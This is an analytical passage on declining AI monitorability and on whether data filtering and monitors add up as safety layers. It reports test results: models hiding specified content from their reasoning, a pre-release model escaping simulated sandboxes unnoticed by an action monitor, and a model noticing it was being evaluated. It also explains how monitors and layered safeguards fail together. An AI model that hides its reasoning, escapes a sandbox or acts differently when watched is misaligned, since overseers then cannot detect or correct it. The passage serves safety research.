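In the UK AI Security Institute's latest assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. They looked mainly at monitors that read a model's actions or written reasoning, not at activation probes.

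The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

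In another test, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

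The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its findings also affect an argument for filtering. Rathi and Radford expected a model without the relevant knowledge to reveal more in its written reasoning. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the weaker that argument becomes, though it may still hold for problems that take far longer than 40 minutes.

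If written reasoning reveals less, developers will depend more on monitors that read activations, the kind that filtering might affect. Anthropic is already moving in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety sooner. He says this is partly because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer could therefore cite such monitors as supporting evidence in a safety case, but by the team's assessment shouldn't let the case depend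 on them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

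The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Under those conclusions, the safety case rests largely on the model's inability to cause harm, which provides less support as models become more capable. Filtering pretraining data can't do much to replace that support, because the relevant capabilities, such as planning and acting covertly, are general.

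Trustworthiness arguments also have a weakness, because alignment tests might provide less evidence if models notice that they are being tested. Such tests were METR's (2026) main point of disagreement when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK institute, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. This doesn't necessarily change the model's behavior, but a developer would have to show that it doesn't.

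### When two layers count as two

With all of these methods in doubt, developers hope that several imperfect layers will add up to a strong one. Suppose a filter fails on 10% of harmful requests, meaning that the model can still answer them usefully, and a monitor misses 10%. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter failed)

If each layer fails on 10% of requests and the failures are unrelated, both layers fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of requests. But suppose 5% of requests have some feature that defeats both layers. For each layer to fail on 10% overall, it must fail on about 5.3% of the rest. If those other failures are unrelated, both layers fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3% of requests. The combination therefore lets through about five times as many requests, even though each layer's failure rate when tested alone is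 still 10%.

Some failures of filtering and probing are clearly unrelated. A wrong setting can disable a probe but can't put knowledge back into a model's weights, and a gap in the filter doesn't stop the probe from running. By contrast, two protections that Anthropic lost on its contractor platforms, blocking and logging, depended on the same setting.

In other cases, the filter and the probe probably fail together. If the same list of dangerous topics guides both the filter and the choice of examples for training the probe, a topic missing from the list gets past both. A more serious case is when someone gives a filtered model a document containing the knowledge it lacks, because the model may also represent that text too crudely for a probe to judge.

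If the filter lets through many documents on a topic, the model will know the topic but will probably also represent it clearly, so the probe should work well where the filter has failed. A smaller leak might leave the model with knowledge it doesn't represent clearly, as with the constellations in Merullo and colleagues' study, but such cases seem to be uncommon.

A separate text classifier shares fewer weaknesses with the filter than a probe does. The developer could reduce the overlap further by having different people define the dangerous topics for the filter and the monitor. A safety case should report how often the monitor misses dangerous requests that the filtered model answers usefully. Multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the filter and the monitor doesn't give that figure.

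Even if the filter and the monitor fail for unrelated reasons, together they offer limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If 1% of requests get past both layers, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Unlike the filter, the monitor can help limit repeated attempts, because a company can close an account after repeated alarms.

### Would good monitoring make filtering unnecessary?

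If a monitor caught nearly all misuse, a filter would prevent little more. The filter would still deprive legitimate users of knowledge and might make the monitor worse. A company can also improve a monitor at any time, but it has to pretrain the model again to change the filter. On this view, the company would do better to spend its money on monitoring than on filtering.

The objection is strongest when the monitor is already good. Let *r* be the share of useful harmful answers that filtering removes, and let *d* and *d*′ be the monitor's detection rates without and with filtering. Filtering reduces the harm that gets through only if:

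(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*′) < 1 − *d*

Suppose filtering removes a third of the useful answers a model would give to harmful requests. If the monitor catches 95% of those requests without filtering, the benefit of filtering disappears once detection falls below 92.5%. If the monitor catches only 40%, detection could fall to 10% before the benefit disappeared. A company with an excellent monitor therefore has good reason to measure how filtering affects detection, because a loss of a few percentage points could cancel the benefit.

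The usual reply is that safeguards fail, which changes the calculation. Suppose the same 95% monitor doesn't run on 5% of traffic. Without filtering, almost 10% of harmful requests now get through. A filter that removes a third of the useful answers to harmful requests would remain worthwhile until the monitor's detection rate on the traffic it does monitor fell to about 90%, twice the-drop that was acceptable before. The filter adds the most when the monitor is off, because it still works then.

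This reply justifies a filter only if the filter removes a substantial share of the dangerous ability. The reply is more convincing for precise biological knowledge than for hacking, where Moonshot's late-stage cuts left most of the ability in place. The objection hardly applies to open-weight models, which may run without any monitor.

Timing also somewhat favours filtering. A developer has to decide whether to filter pretraining data before it can test any monitor on the finished model. If it skips filtering because it expects good monitoring, it is relying on a monitor it hasn't yet tested on that model, and the UK institute finds that models are becoming harder to monitor. If the monitor turns out to be inadequate, the developer can still add unlearning or restrict access, but it can no longer filter that model's pretraining data.
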